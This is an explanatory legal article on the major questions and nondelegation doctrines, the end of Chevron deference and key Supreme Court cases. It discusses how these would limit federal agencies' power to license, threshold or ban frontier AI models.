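# The major questions doctrine, the nondelegation doctrine and federal agency power over frontier AI

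## How a federal agency gets power over AI, and how courts check it

The US federal government regulates most industries through agencies, which carry out the laws Congress passes. For example, the Food and Drug Administration decides which medicines may be sold, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits pollution from power plants. An agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress gives it that power, according to a Supreme Court rule quoted in *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research staff.

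Courts use two doctrines to check agency power. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency or President claiming a power of vast economic and political significance must show that Congress clearly authorized it. Under the nondelegation doctrine, the Constitution forbids Congress to transfer its legislative power to anyone else. Both affect how far the federal government can control the most capable AI models.

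### The controls at issue

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. This year's frontier model may be ordinary next year, so a rule about frontier models needs a way to determine which models it covers.

A compute threshold is a rule that applies to a model once its training uses more than a stated number of arithmetic operations, such as 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Licensing means having to get government permission before training, releasing or exporting a model. A deployment ban is a government order that forbids a developer to release a model or requires it to withdraw one already in use. In practice the three overlap. A rule might require licenses only above a threshold, and an agency that refuses a license to release a model has in effect banned its deployment.

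As of December 2026, no federal statute specifically regulates frontier models. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was still no consensus and that President Trump still opposed regulation. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) recorded three proposals by December 4 that would let the government block dangerous models, but none is law. An agency that wants to license or ban a frontier model must therefore find the power in a statute that Congress wrote for another purpose.

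### Agencies and delegation

Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the federal government's legislative powers. Congress cannot settle every detail of every field, so it passes statutes that give agencies or the President power to make binding rules or decisions. Such a grant of power is called a delegation. Agencies use delegated power to issue regulations, decide who gets a license and take enforcement action against violators.

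The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets the default procedures for agency action and judicial review. The act defines agencies to include executive departments, such as the Department of Commerce, and independent regulatory commissions. The definition excludes Congress and the courts, and the Supreme Court has held that it also excludes the President, according to the Congressional Research Service. A company that objects to a presidential order therefore usually sues the officials who carry it out.

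Statutes vary in how much discretion they give agencies. The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the leading modern decision on how courts read agency statutes, gives examples. Some statutes let the agency define a single term. For instance, nuclear operators must report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines that phrase by regulation. Others let an agency fill in the details of a scheme that Congress has outlined. Still others use a flexible term, as when Congress told the EPA to regulate certain power plants if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary". A flexible term still limits the agency. The Court has held, for example, that "appropriate" in that provision required the EPA to consider costs.

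### How a company gets to court

A developer that thinks an agency has gone too far can ask a federal court to set the action aside. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) lets anyone sue who suffers a legal wrong from agency action or is adversely affected by it, according to *Judicial Review of Agency Action*, a sourcebook from the Administrative Conference of the United States. Most suits start in a district court, though some statutes send certain challenges directly to a court of appeals. The APA does not provide money damages.

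The plaintiff first has to show standing, which requires a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the agency's action caused and that a favorable ruling would probably cure. A developer that the agency bars from releasing its own model has such an injury, but a citizen who merely disapproves of the government's AI policy does not.

The agency's action must also be final, meaning that the agency has finished deciding and that legal consequences follow. Some courts have refused to review press releases and negotiating positions, and nonbinding guidance is often unreviewable too. An AI company that agrees to "voluntary" testing under informal pressure may therefore have no final action to challenge.

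A company need not wait for a penalty before suing, because a rule is normally ripe for challenge once firms must either comply or risk serious sanctions. The default time limit for suing is six years. The Congressional Research Service explains that, since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Corner Post* decision, this period starts when the rule injures the particular plaintiff, so a company founded long after a rule took effect may still have time to sue.

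Once the case is properly in court, the judge can strike the action down on several grounds. The agency may have exceeded its statute, violated the Constitution or skipped a required procedure, such as giving the public notice of a proposed rule and a chance to comment. Or its decision may be "arbitrary and capricious", which in practice means badly reasoned. On that last ground, the judge asks whether the agency examined the relevant data and gave a satisfactory explanation for its choice, not whether it chose the best policy. An agency with clear authority to set a compute threshold could still lose if it never explained why it chose 10^26 over 10^25, though courts are sometimes especially deferential to agencies' scientific and technical predictions.

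### Chevron deference and its end

Many disputes about whether an agency exceeded its statutory authority depend on words that Congress left unclear. From 1984 to 2024, courts resolved these disputes with a two-step method named after *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*. The court first used the ordinary tools of interpretation to determine whether Congress had addressed the precise issue. If Congress had, the court applied its answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even if the judges would have read the words differently.

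*Chevron* concerned the term "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. The EPA had let states treat all the polluting devices in one industrial grouping as a single source, as if they were under one "bubble". The Court found that Congress had not settled whether the term allowed this, and it accepted the EPA's view. It later justified this deference by presuming that when Congress leaves an ambiguity in a statute an agency administers, it wants the agency to resolve it.

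The case that ended Chevron deference concerned herring boats. A federal fisheries statute lets regulators require fishing vessels to carry observers. It makes three groups pay for them and caps the fees for two of those groups at two or three percent of the value of the catch. It does not address whether Atlantic herring boats have to pay. The National Marine Fisheries Service nevertheless issued a rule making them pay for some of their observers, at up to $710 a day. The agency estimated that this could cut a vessel owner's annual returns by as much as 20 percent. Two courts of appeals upheld the rule. The one in Washington found the statute not "wholly unambiguous" and deferred to the agency.

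In June 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, by six votes to two in *Loper Bright*, in which Justice Jackson took no part, and by six to three in a companion case, *Relentless*. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, relied on section 706 of the APA, under which the reviewing court decides "all relevant questions of law". He reasoned that Congress does not delegate power to an agency merely by writing an ambiguous statute. The ambiguity may be an accident or a point nobody considered, and judges must still find the statute's best reading themselves. They may give an agency's view weight according to its power to persuade, known as Skidmore weight after a 1944 case, which depends on factors such as how thorough and consistent the agency has been. The Court left in force earlier decisions that had relied on *Chevron*, and it sent both cases back without deciding who must pay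 for the observers on herring boats.

In the oral argument transcript of the Supreme Court's *Relentless, Inc. v. Department of Commerce* (2024), Justice Kagan asked the fishermen's lawyer, Roman Martinez, to imagine that Congress had passed an AI bill full of delegations. She said the bill would be bound to contain gaps, because Congress "can hardly see a week in the future" on AI, and that Congress would want people who know about AI to fill them. Martinez answered that Congress has to set the rules for AI and can delegate some policymaking discretion, but that courts should interpret what it wrote. Martinez's side won, with Justice Thomas among the six justices in the majority. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Needs Congress to Help on AI, Clarence Thomas Says* (2026) reported that Thomas has since made a similar appeal to lawmakers, telling an audience in Texas that Congress should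 have dealt with some matters through legislation.

Kagan's worry is serious for old statutes with vague language. It has less force for a new statute because, as Justice Kavanaugh said at the same hearing, Congress can tell an agency to set "reasonable" or "appropriate" limits, which leaves the agency room to respond to conditions five or ten years later. Martinez agreed, and the opinion did too in substance. Where the best reading of a statute is that it gives the agency discretion, the court must respect the grant, fix its boundaries and make sure that the agency reasons properly within them. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *After Chevron* (2024) adds that *Chevron* never governed this kind of express discretion. An agency told to set reasonable safety conditions for frontier models would therefore keep considerable latitude, but courts would no longer defer to an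 agency that reads a licensing power into an unclear phrase.

Courts have not settled what to do when a statute is unclear about whether a court or an agency decides what a term means. In *The Nondelegation Doctrine After Loper Bright*, Keane separates doubt over a word's meaning, which judges now resolve, from doubt over whether Congress left the definition to the agency. Lawyers defending agencies have a strong incentive to argue that their cases involve the second kind of doubt, and Keane expects them to do so. Keane argues that reading statutes to give agencies this power would usually violate the nondelegation doctrine, but that conclusion depends on a much stricter version of the doctrine than the Supreme Court applies.

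It is also uncertain how much power agencies have lost. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024), the Congressional Research Service expected the effect to fall mainly on the lower courts, since the Supreme Court had not deferred to an agency under *Chevron* since 2016. It also thought judges might soften the change by giving agencies' interpretations more weight under *Skidmore*, or by finding more readily that Congress had delegated authority to an agency.

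### Did Congress grant the power, and could it?

A hypothetical case shows two ways an AI rule can fail in court. Congress passes a Computer Security Act that directs the Secretary of Commerce to "set reasonable security standards for computer systems". Years later, the Secretary issues a rule under the Act that requires a license from the department to release any AI model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A developer sues, arguing that Congress authorized standards for protecting computers from intruders, not a power to decide which AI models the public may use. This argument concerns only what the statute means, so if the court agrees, it strikes down the rule but leaves the Act in force. Congress can still grant the department that power by passing a law that clearly does so.

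Suppose instead that the Act had read: "The Secretary may grant or refuse licenses for AI models on any terms the Secretary thinks fit." Congress would clearly have granted the power, so the developer would have to argue that the Constitution does not let Congress hand over a decision of that size with no guidance on which models to refuse, or why. If that argument succeeded, the licensing provision itself would be void. To save it, Congress would have to settle more of the policy itself, not just restate the grant in plainer words.

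Courts apply the major questions doctrine to the statutory question, requiring clearer authorization from Congress when an agency claims very large power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), for example, the Court rejected an EPA plan to change how the country generates electricity. The nondelegation doctrine addresses the constitutional question, and its current test requires only that the statute supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. A developer could also raise other constitutional objections, such as free speech, but those would apply equally if Congress had written the rule itself.

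Courts usually take the statutory question first because they prefer not to decide a constitutional question when a narrower ground will do. The two questions are related. *Article I, Section 1*, a joint commentary by Eskridge, a Yale law professor, and Rao, a federal appeals judge, describes the major questions doctrine as a way to serve the values behind nondelegation by reading statutes narrowly. The statutory question would remain even if Congress set up a dedicated AI regulator. Brookings' *The Supreme Court’s major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023) warned that nobody could know whether such a regulator's important decisions would survive in court, because the Court had defined a major question so loosely.

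Neither doctrine limits what state legislatures enact. The nondelegation doctrine comes from the clause that gives federal legislative power to Congress, and the major questions doctrine is a way of reading federal statutes. Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists, but state legislatures have what Eskridge and Rao call plenary authority, a general power to make law, so a state needs no federal authorization to write a compute threshold into its own law. Congress could override that law by statute, although Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three December proposals would displace stronger state laws. A federal agency that tried to override the state law by regulation would have to show that Congress had given it that power.

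## What makes a question "major"

The major questions doctrine applies only to what the Supreme Court calls "extraordinary cases", which no statute or decision defines. A judge first decides whether the power an agency claims is major. If it is, the agency must show clear congressional authorization, and a reading of the statute that would be enough in an ordinary case may not be. The Commerce Secretary in the earlier example would have a much harder case if a court called the 10^26 licensing rule major. Most of the law on which powers are major comes from decisions between 2000 and 2023, before the February 2026 tariff ruling, *Learning Resources v. Trump*.

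### Tobacco and the early cases

Lawyers usually date the doctrine from the Supreme Court's decision in *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000). A 1938 statute lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate "drugs" and "devices", including articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". In 1996 the agency concluded that nicotine was a drug and cigarettes were devices for delivering it. It banned cigarette sales to anyone under 18, made shops check the identification of buyers under 27 and restricted advertising. The FDA had found that tobacco-related illness killed more than 400,000 people a year and that 82 percent of adult smokers had first tried a cigarette before 18.

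The Court rejected the rules by five votes to four, mostly through ordinary statutory interpretation. The statute requires the FDA to keep unsafe devices off the market, and the agency had found tobacco unsafe. If the statute covered cigarettes, the FDA would have had to ban them, yet Congress had passed several tobacco laws that left them on sale. The agency had also denied for decades that it had the power to regulate tobacco.

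Justice O'Connor then added that in "extraordinary cases" a court has reason to hesitate before finding that Congress implicitly delegated a power. She was confident that Congress would not hand over a decision of such "economic and political significance" in "so cryptic a fashion". Levin's *The Major Questions Doctrine*, a critical history of these cases in the California Law Review, points out that this passage followed a long conventional reading of the statute. The case was extraordinary because of everything O'Connor had already described, and she did not single out its economic importance.

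O'Connor drew on *MCI v. AT&T*, a 1994 decision about the Federal Communications Commission's power to "modify any requirement" of its statute. The commission had used that power to excuse every long-distance telephone company except AT&T from filing its rates. Justice Scalia wrote that to modify something is to change it moderately, and that the commission had changed a central part of the statute.

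*Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006) concerned assisted suicide rather than money. The Attorney General could cancel a doctor's registration to prescribe controlled drugs if he found it "inconsistent with the public interest". He claimed that this let him act against doctors who prescribed drugs for assisted suicide, even where state law allowed it. The Court refused to read such an unusual power into such general words, noting that the country was intensely debating assisted suicide and that the Attorney General had no medical expertise.

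*King v. Burwell* (2015) involved billions of dollars in health-insurance tax credits. The Court declined to defer to the IRS because the agency had no expertise in health insurance, but it interpreted the statute itself and upheld the credits. At that stage, an agency could lose deference on a major question and still win the case.

### Greenhouse gas permits

The doctrine's best-known formula comes from the Supreme Court's *Util. Air Regulatory Grp. v. E.P.A* (2014), known as *Utility Air*. The Clean Air Act requires a permit to build or modify a facility that could emit 250 tons a year of "any air pollutant", or 100 tons for some types of facility. Operating a facility that could emit 100 tons a year requires a separate permit. When the EPA set greenhouse gas standards for new cars, it concluded that the permit programs now covered greenhouse gases too.

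Those thresholds suited pollutants that only large plants emit in bulk. Facilities emit far more greenhouse gas, so the EPA's reading would have covered office buildings, hotels and big shops. The agency estimated that the number of facilities needing operating permits would rise from under 15,000 to about 6.1 million, and that the new permits would cost $147 billion. The EPA tried to avoid this by raising the threshold for greenhouse gases to 100,000 tons, at least temporarily.

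The Court held that the EPA could not rewrite the numbers in a statute to make its own reading workable, and said it expects Congress to speak clearly before an agency makes decisions of vast "economic and political significance". The ruling still left the EPA with most of what it wanted. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. Environmental Protection Agency*, the agency could require greenhouse gas controls at facilities that already needed permits for other pollutants. The government's lawyer had told the justices that these facilities produced about 83 percent of greenhouse gas emissions from stationary sources, compared with 3 percent for the additional facilities the EPA wanted to cover. The EPA lost its power over the smaller share because that power would have reached so many businesses that had never needed a permit.

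### Evictions and vaccines

Two emergency rulings during the Covid pandemic turned the doctrine into a regular obstacle for agencies. In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had barred landlords from evicting tenants in areas with high Covid transmission, arguing that evicted people move and carry the virus. It relied on a 1944 statute that allows measures "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease.

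The CDC's eviction moratorium covered at least 80 percent of the country, where between 6 million and 17 million tenants were at risk of eviction. The Court used the nearly $50 billion that Congress had provided in rental assistance as a rough measure of the moratorium's economic effect. It called the statute a "wafer-thin reed" for so large a power, and the CDC had never claimed such power before. Congress had extended an earlier moratorium once and then let it lapse, and state law normally governs the landlord-tenant relationship.

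In January 2022, in *NFIB v. OSHA*, the Court blocked an Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rule that required employers with at least 100 workers to have their staff vaccinated against Covid or tested every week. The rule affected 84 million people. OSHA may issue emergency standards when employees face "grave danger" from harmful agents or new hazards. The majority found it "telling" that the agency had never adopted such a measure in its half century of existence. It also reasoned that Covid spreads at home, in schools and at sports events, so the rule was a general public health measure, which Congress had not authorized OSHA to issue.

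### West Virginia v. EPA

The Supreme Court first used the name "major questions doctrine" in a majority opinion in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022). The case concerned section 111 of the Clean Air Act, under which the EPA sets emission limits for categories of industrial plant. The agency first picks the "best system of emission reduction" that has been "adequately demonstrated", taking account of cost and energy needs. It then bases the limit on how far that system would cut emissions. For existing plants, the states write the rules that put the limit into effect.

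Until 2015, the EPA based these limits on measures that made each plant run more cleanly, such as filters and scrubbers. The Clean Power Plan of that year also began with improvements at individual coal plants, but the EPA calculated that these would achieve little. Most of the reduction was to come from "generation shifting", which meant producing less electricity from coal and more from natural gas, wind and solar. No existing coal plant could meet the limits unless its owner ran it less, invested in a cleaner plant or bought emission credits.

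The EPA projected that coal's share of national electricity would fall from 38 percent in 2014 to 27 percent in 2030. It also projected billions of dollars in compliance costs, dozens of plant closures and tens of thousands of lost jobs. The government's energy statisticians expected electricity prices to stay 10 percent higher in many states.

The plan never took effect, because the Court suspended it in 2016 and the Trump administration repealed it in 2019. The Court still ruled on it in June 2022, holding by six votes to three that the EPA had exceeded its power. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the agency had discovered a new and transformative power in the vague language of a provision it had used only a handful of times since 1970. He added that Congress had "conspicuously and repeatedly declined to enact" a similar program. If the EPA could decide that 27 percent was the best share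 for coal, he reasoned, a later rule might force coal plants to stop generating altogether.

Justice Kagan's dissent disputed nearly every part of that description. She pointed out that power companies had met the plan's national target without it, mainly by shifting generation, so the rule would have changed little or nothing. She added that the statute required the EPA to weigh costs and energy needs, which would rule out closing the whole coal industry. She also argued that conventional controls could be just as drastic. The Trump administration had concluded that requiring carbon-capture equipment would almost certainly close every affected coal plant.

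### Biden v. Nebraska

A year later the Court applied the doctrine to a federal benefit, student debt cancellation. During a war or national emergency, the Higher Education Relief Opportunities for Students (HEROES) Act of 2003 lets the Secretary of Education "waive or modify" legal provisions on federal student aid. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Invalidates Student Loan Cancellation Policy Under the HEROES Act* (2023), the Biden administration relied on the Covid emergency in seeking to cancel up to $20,000 of debt for certain borrowers. About 43 million people qualified, and the plan would have cancelled some $430 billion.

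The Court struck the plan down six to three. According to *'Modify' Means Modify*, an analysis of the decision by the law firm Dechert, the majority followed standard principles of interpretation, and the major questions doctrine reinforced the result. Roberts read "modify" as the Court had in the 1994 telephone case. He concluded that the Secretary could adjust the loan program but not replace its narrow rules for forgiving debt with a new and far broader scheme.

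He then explained why the doctrine led to the same result. Earlier secretaries had used the Act only for modest changes, and Congress had considered many loan-forgiveness bills without passing this plan. The plan would cost about ten times the $50 billion that the Court had considered significant in the eviction case. The government argued that the doctrine should cover only the power to regulate people, not the power to give them benefits. The majority saw no reason for that distinction, since control of public spending is one of Congress's most important powers.

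In dissent, Kagan argued that the HEROES Act's text authorized the plan. Frost Brown Todd's *Student Loan Relief Denied in 6-3 Decision by the Supreme Court* reports that she stressed the statute's breadth, since it let the Secretary waive or modify "any" provision in an emergency. The facts gave her a stronger case than she had in *West Virginia*, because Congress had written the Act for emergencies that affect student borrowers and the Education Department already ran the loans. The Court still struck down the plan, which suggests that enormous cost and a sharp break with past practice can outweigh a close match between the agency and its subject.

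### Large powers that survived

In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), by contrast, the Court found that the EPA had the power to regulate greenhouse gases, although the subject was climate change and the agency had never regulated these gases. Several states wanted the EPA to limit emissions from new cars. The agency refused, arguing that it had no such power and that the tobacco case supported its position. The Court held, by five votes to four, that greenhouse gases plainly fit the Clean Air Act's definition of an air pollutant, which includes any physical or chemical substance that enters the outdoor air.

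The majority saw nothing in the Act that conflicted with that reading. The FDA would have had to ban cigarettes, whereas the EPA would only have to add one more standard to those it already set for cars. The Supreme Court later relied on this difference in *Utility Air*, describing the car standards as a "modest step". The earlier case was unusual, though, because the EPA was denying that it had the power.

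The other example is *Biden v. Missouri*, which the Court decided on the same day as the workplace vaccine case. The Department of Health and Human Services had required vaccination, with medical and religious exemptions, for about 10 million workers at hospitals and other facilities that accept Medicare and Medicaid money. It relied mainly on its power to set conditions "necessary in the interest of the health and safety" of patients. Five justices let the rule take effect. The department had never required vaccination before, but it had long required facilities to control infections as a condition of funding, and the majority treated this rule as another such condition.

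In both cases an agency used a familiar tool on an industry it already supervised, for the purpose Congress had given it. Kagan's dissent in *West Virginia* offers a theory that fits this pattern. She argued that agencies had lost the earlier cases because they had regulated subjects they knew little about and because their actions conflicted with the rest of the statute. For example, the FDA could not both regulate cigarettes and keep unsafe products off the market, and the EPA had to change numbers that Congress had written into law.

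Her theory explains the older decisions well, but six justices rejected it, and it would also have saved the Clean Power Plan, so it is a poor guide to what the present Court will do. The Court also upheld each of the two surviving powers by only a single vote, and Kagan said of the *Massachusetts* majority that "that Court was not this Court". *Missouri* is more encouraging for an agency today because Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh voted to uphold the rule.

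### The indicators

Seven indicators recur in these opinions. None is sufficient by itself, and the Court has found a question major, or withheld deference on that ground, in cases that lacked one or more of them.

| Indicator | Where it counted against an agency | Evidence that it does not settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Student loans: $430 billion | The assisted-suicide case did not turn on cost |
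| Number of people affected | Workplace vaccines: 84 million | A vaccine rule for 10 million health workers survived |
| Political controversy | Assisted suicide | Climate policy was controversial in *Massachusetts* too |
| Novelty of the claimed power | Generation shifting | The EPA had never regulated greenhouse gases before *Massachusetts* |
| Old or minor provision put to new use | Section 111 for existing power plants | The student-loan statute was recent and directly on the subject |
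| Lack of expertise | CDC and housing | The Education Department ran the student loans |
| Bills that Congress rejected | Carbon trading | *Massachusetts* gave no weight to later failures to legislate |

The justices disagree most about rejected bills. Roberts cited failed 2009 proposals for a carbon-trading system, which would have let companies buy and sell emission allowances under a cap. Kagan objected that the votes of a later Congress are poor evidence of what an earlier one meant. Justice Gorsuch, in a separate opinion in *West Virginia*, replied that the Court uses such bills only to decide whether a question is major, not to interpret the statute. That answers part of the objection, but a failed bill is ambiguous evidence even of importance, since Congress may drop a proposal because it is trivial, badly drafted or unnecessary.

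Agency expertise is similarly hard to use as a test. Roberts cited a budget request in which the EPA admitted that predicting trends in the electricity system took skills "not traditionally needed in EPA regulatory development". Kagan cited a 2011 decision in which the Court said that Congress trusted the EPA to balance environmental benefits against the nation's energy needs. Gorsuch thought a mismatch between agency and subject was relevant but unnecessary. His early example of the doctrine was an 1897 case in which the Court denied the railroad regulator a power over railroad rates.

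Gorsuch also sorted the indicators differently from Roberts. For him, a question is major because of its political significance, its economic size or its intrusion on matters that belong to the states. He considered an old statute, a lack of past practice and a lack of expertise only at the second step, as evidence of whether Congress clearly granted the power. Roberts used all three to show that the question was major. Under Gorsuch's approach, an agency that issues a modest rule under an old statute might therefore never have to show clear authorization.

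### No fixed threshold

In *Economic Significance in the Major Questions Doctrine*, Oh Lam (2024) looks for a pattern in the economic facts of these cases and sorts the courts' evidence under nine headings, including the number of people affected, the number of companies affected, compliance costs and the size of the regulated industry. She also quotes the factors Kavanaugh listed in 2017, as an appeals judge in a dispute over internet regulation: the money involved, the overall economic effect, the number of people affected and the degree of public and congressional attention. He acknowledged that there was no bright-line test.

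The dollar amounts in the cases are not directly comparable because they measure different things. The figure of about $50 billion in the eviction case was public money for renters, which the Court used as a stand-in for the burden on landlords. The $147 billion in the greenhouse gas permit case was a cost to businesses, and the $430 billion in the student loan case was debt that the government would no longer collect. Oh Lam asks whether a rule must be both economically and politically significant. The assisted suicide case, in which the Court needed no dollar figure, suggests that great political importance can be enough.

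Even the figures for a single rule can support opposite conclusions. Roberts cited a forecast that the Clean Power Plan would reduce national output by at least a trillion dollars by 2040. Kagan answered that this came to a few tenths of one percent. The EPA had also expected annual benefits of $32 billion to $54 billion by 2030, against costs of $5 billion to $8 billion. The majority counted costs without subtracting benefits, which makes sense if the aim is to measure how much power an agency is claiming rather than to judge whether its policy is wise.

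The executive branch uses numerical cutoffs to decide which regulations need a full cost-benefit analysis. For many years the main cutoff was an annual economic effect of $100 million. Oh Lam notes that such classifications do not bind the courts, and the figure is far smaller than those in the major questions cases. A court that adopted the $100 million cutoff would have to treat many routine regulations as extraordinary.

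The age of the statute doesn't provide a cutoff either. In Lam's table, 77 years separate the public health statute from the eviction ruling, but only 20 separate the HEROES Act from the student-loan ruling. The longest gap is 87 years, for the vaccine rule for health workers, which the Court upheld.

### Is the test too vague?

Levin argues that the Court's criteria appear arbitrary and may be inherently so, and that the Court has made no serious effort to define the doctrine's outer limits. He finds that the constitutional principle Gorsuch offers as the doctrine's basis gives no reason to distinguish large rules from small ones, because if the problem is that agencies make law that only Congress may make, both are equally objectionable. Levin also worries that judges who must decide what is important will decide according to their politics.

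The doctrine's defenders think the cases give more guidance than this. Roberts described an identifiable body of law about the recurring problem of agencies claiming far more power than Congress could reasonably have meant to give them. Gorsuch added that his triggers come from decided cases and that courts have long applied other clear-statement rules, which require plain text before a statute can have certain effects. He conceded that people can argue over which subjects are important and which are details, but noted that Chief Justice Marshall drew that distinction as early as 1825.

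The defenders are right that some cases are easy. A power that no agency has used before, that affects tens of millions of people and that Congress has recently debated is very likely to be major. Levin is more persuasive on harder cases, because several indicators depend on how broadly a judge describes the agency's action. The Clean Power Plan could be described as an ordinary limit on power plant pollution or, because of how the EPA regulated that pollution, as an unprecedented decision about the nation's energy supply. The health-worker rule could likewise be described as one more infection-control condition or as the first federal vaccine mandate for hospital staff. None of the opinions gives lower courts a rule for choosing between such descriptions.

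## How clear the authorization must be

The U.S. Supreme Court justices disagree about how clearly Congress must authorize a major power. They debated the question at length in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, which held 6–3 on February 20, 2026, that an emergency statute gave President Trump no power to impose tariffs. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, and two of those three disagreed about what the doctrine is.

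### The tariffs and the statute

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the President respond to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad, if he first declares a national emergency. He may then "regulate", "block", "compel" or "prohibit" many kinds of dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, including "importation or exportation". Earlier Presidents had used the Act for measures such as blocking diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone and forbidding transactions with people who threatened the Middle East peace process.

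In early 2025 Trump declared one emergency over drug trafficking and another over trade deficits. In response to the drug emergency, he put a 25 percent tariff on most goods from Canada and Mexico and a 10 percent tariff on most goods from China. In response to the trade emergency, he put a tariff of at least 10 percent on imports from every trading partner, with higher rates for dozens of countries. He changed the rates often, and the total tariff on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent at one point. The government collected more than $200 billion, according to Levin's essay *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* in The Regulatory Review.

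IEEPA does not mention tariffs, duties or taxes. The government relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart in the Act. The government conceded that the Constitution gives the President no peacetime tariff power, so the Act was the only possible source of authority for the tariffs.

Small businesses and a group of states challenged the tariffs in two different courts. The justices held that only the Court of International Trade could hear such a challenge. They therefore ordered the dismissal of *Learning Resources*, which had begun in a district court, and struck down the tariffs in a companion case, *V.O.S. Selections*.

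### Which parts had six votes

Chief Justice Roberts wrote the lead opinion, but a majority of the justices joined only parts of it, and only those parts are the opinion of the Court.

| Part | Subject | Justices |
|---|---|---|
| I | The tariffs and the lawsuits | Six |
| II-A-1 | The Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress | Six |
| II-A-2 | The major questions doctrine | Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett |
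| II-B | "Regulate ... importation" does not include tariffs | Six |
| III | The President lacked clear authorization | Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett |

Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson supplied the other three votes for the majority parts, which decide the case on the meaning of the statute. Roberts wrote that "regulate" is a broad word but that people do not usually take it to include taxing. Many federal statutes let officials regulate something, but the government could not name one in which that power included a power to tax. It conceded, for example, that the Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate securities trading but may not tax it. The government's reading would also have made IEEPA partly unconstitutional, because the Act covers exports as well as imports and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

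The government replied that because the Act lets the President stop imports altogether, it should also let him take the milder step of imposing a tariff. The majority answered that a tariff differs in kind from the other powers on the list because it raises money for the Treasury from American importers. The majority declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports.

Roberts applied the major questions doctrine in a plurality section of his opinion, which only Gorsuch and Barrett joined. He noted that when Congress delegates tariff power, it uses words such as "duty" and sets strict limits. One statute allows a surcharge of at most 15 percent for 150 days, and others require an investigation first. No President had used IEEPA for tariffs in its half century. The government itself cited projections that the tariffs would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion and that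 related trade agreements could be worth $15 trillion. Those sums were far larger than in any earlier major questions case. Roberts concluded that the President needed clear authorization for a power of that size, and that a general power to regulate imports did not provide it.

Levin observes in The Regulatory Review that Kagan reached the same result as Roberts for essentially the same reasons without the major questions doctrine, and that nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests he needed it. Levin concludes that the doctrine may matter less than it had seemed to. His conclusion is largely right about the tariff case but less secure as a forecast, because the three dissenters also accept the doctrine. They thought the tariffs satisfied it and that it should not apply to foreign affairs.

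### Gorsuch: a rule that protects Congress

Justice Gorsuch regards the major questions doctrine as a clear-statement rule that protects Congress's legislative power under Article I. An official who claims an extraordinary power must identify clear statutory authority for it, even if the ordinary meaning of the statute would cover the claim. He accepts that this puts the executive branch at a disadvantage.

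His defense is partly historical. He argues that courts have long been suspicious of people who claim unusual powers on someone else's behalf. In an English case of 1786, a company of knife-makers with broad power over its members searched a workshop and seized some badly made forks. The court ruled that confiscation was an extraordinary power that Parliament had to grant expressly. In an Alabama case of 1857, a town whose charter let it license liquor sellers had set the price of a license at $1,000. The court found that this amounted to a ban on selling liquor, which the charter did not expressly authorize.

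Gorsuch also argues that a court's error is harder to correct when it wrongly finds that Congress gave the President a power than when it wrongly denies him one. Congress can take the power back only through a new law, which the President has a strong incentive to veto, but he would gladly sign a bill granting a power the court had denied him.

The rule does not require any particular word. Gorsuch wrote that "tariff", "duty" or "tax on imported goods" would have been enough in IEEPA. But the language has to be specific, and "regulate" could describe almost anything a government does.

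Levin says Gorsuch never suggested he would have voted differently without the major questions doctrine, but Gorsuch came closer to suggesting it than Levin allows. He wrote that tariffs fit the dictionary definition of "regulate" because they set rules that govern imports, and he thought IEEPA was as broadly worded as the statutes in the earlier major questions cases. But he also joined the part of Roberts's opinion that rejects the tariffs based on the statute's text, so it is uncertain how he would have voted without the doctrine.

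### Barrett: text in context

Justice Barrett joined all of Roberts's opinion and wrote separately to answer Gorsuch. She treats the doctrine as part of ordinary interpretation. Readers understand words in context, and the context of a federal statute includes the Constitution. Because Article I gives legislative power to Congress, a reasonable reader expects Congress to make the largest policy decisions itself. A judge may use that expectation to find a statute's most natural meaning, but never to reject that meaning.

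Justice Barrett's best-known illustration comes from her concurrence in *Biden v. Nebraska*, the student-loan case. A parent hands a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun. The babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days, with a night in a hotel. The children no doubt have fun, but most people would think the babysitter had gone beyond her instructions.

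Gorsuch replied that Barrett's "common sense" reading of the example already depends on his own special rule about delegated power. The babysitter acts for the parents, and people expect someone in that position to get clear permission before doing anything extraordinary. If one parent had given the same instruction to the other, the trip might have been fine.

Barrett answers that a judge who rejects the best reading of a statute to keep a decision with Congress is making policy rather than interpreting the law. If the Constitution allows Congress to give the President a power, she asked, "who are we to get in the way?" She is also willing to find authorization in less obvious clues, whereas she understands Gorsuch to require precise language for every major power Congress delegates.

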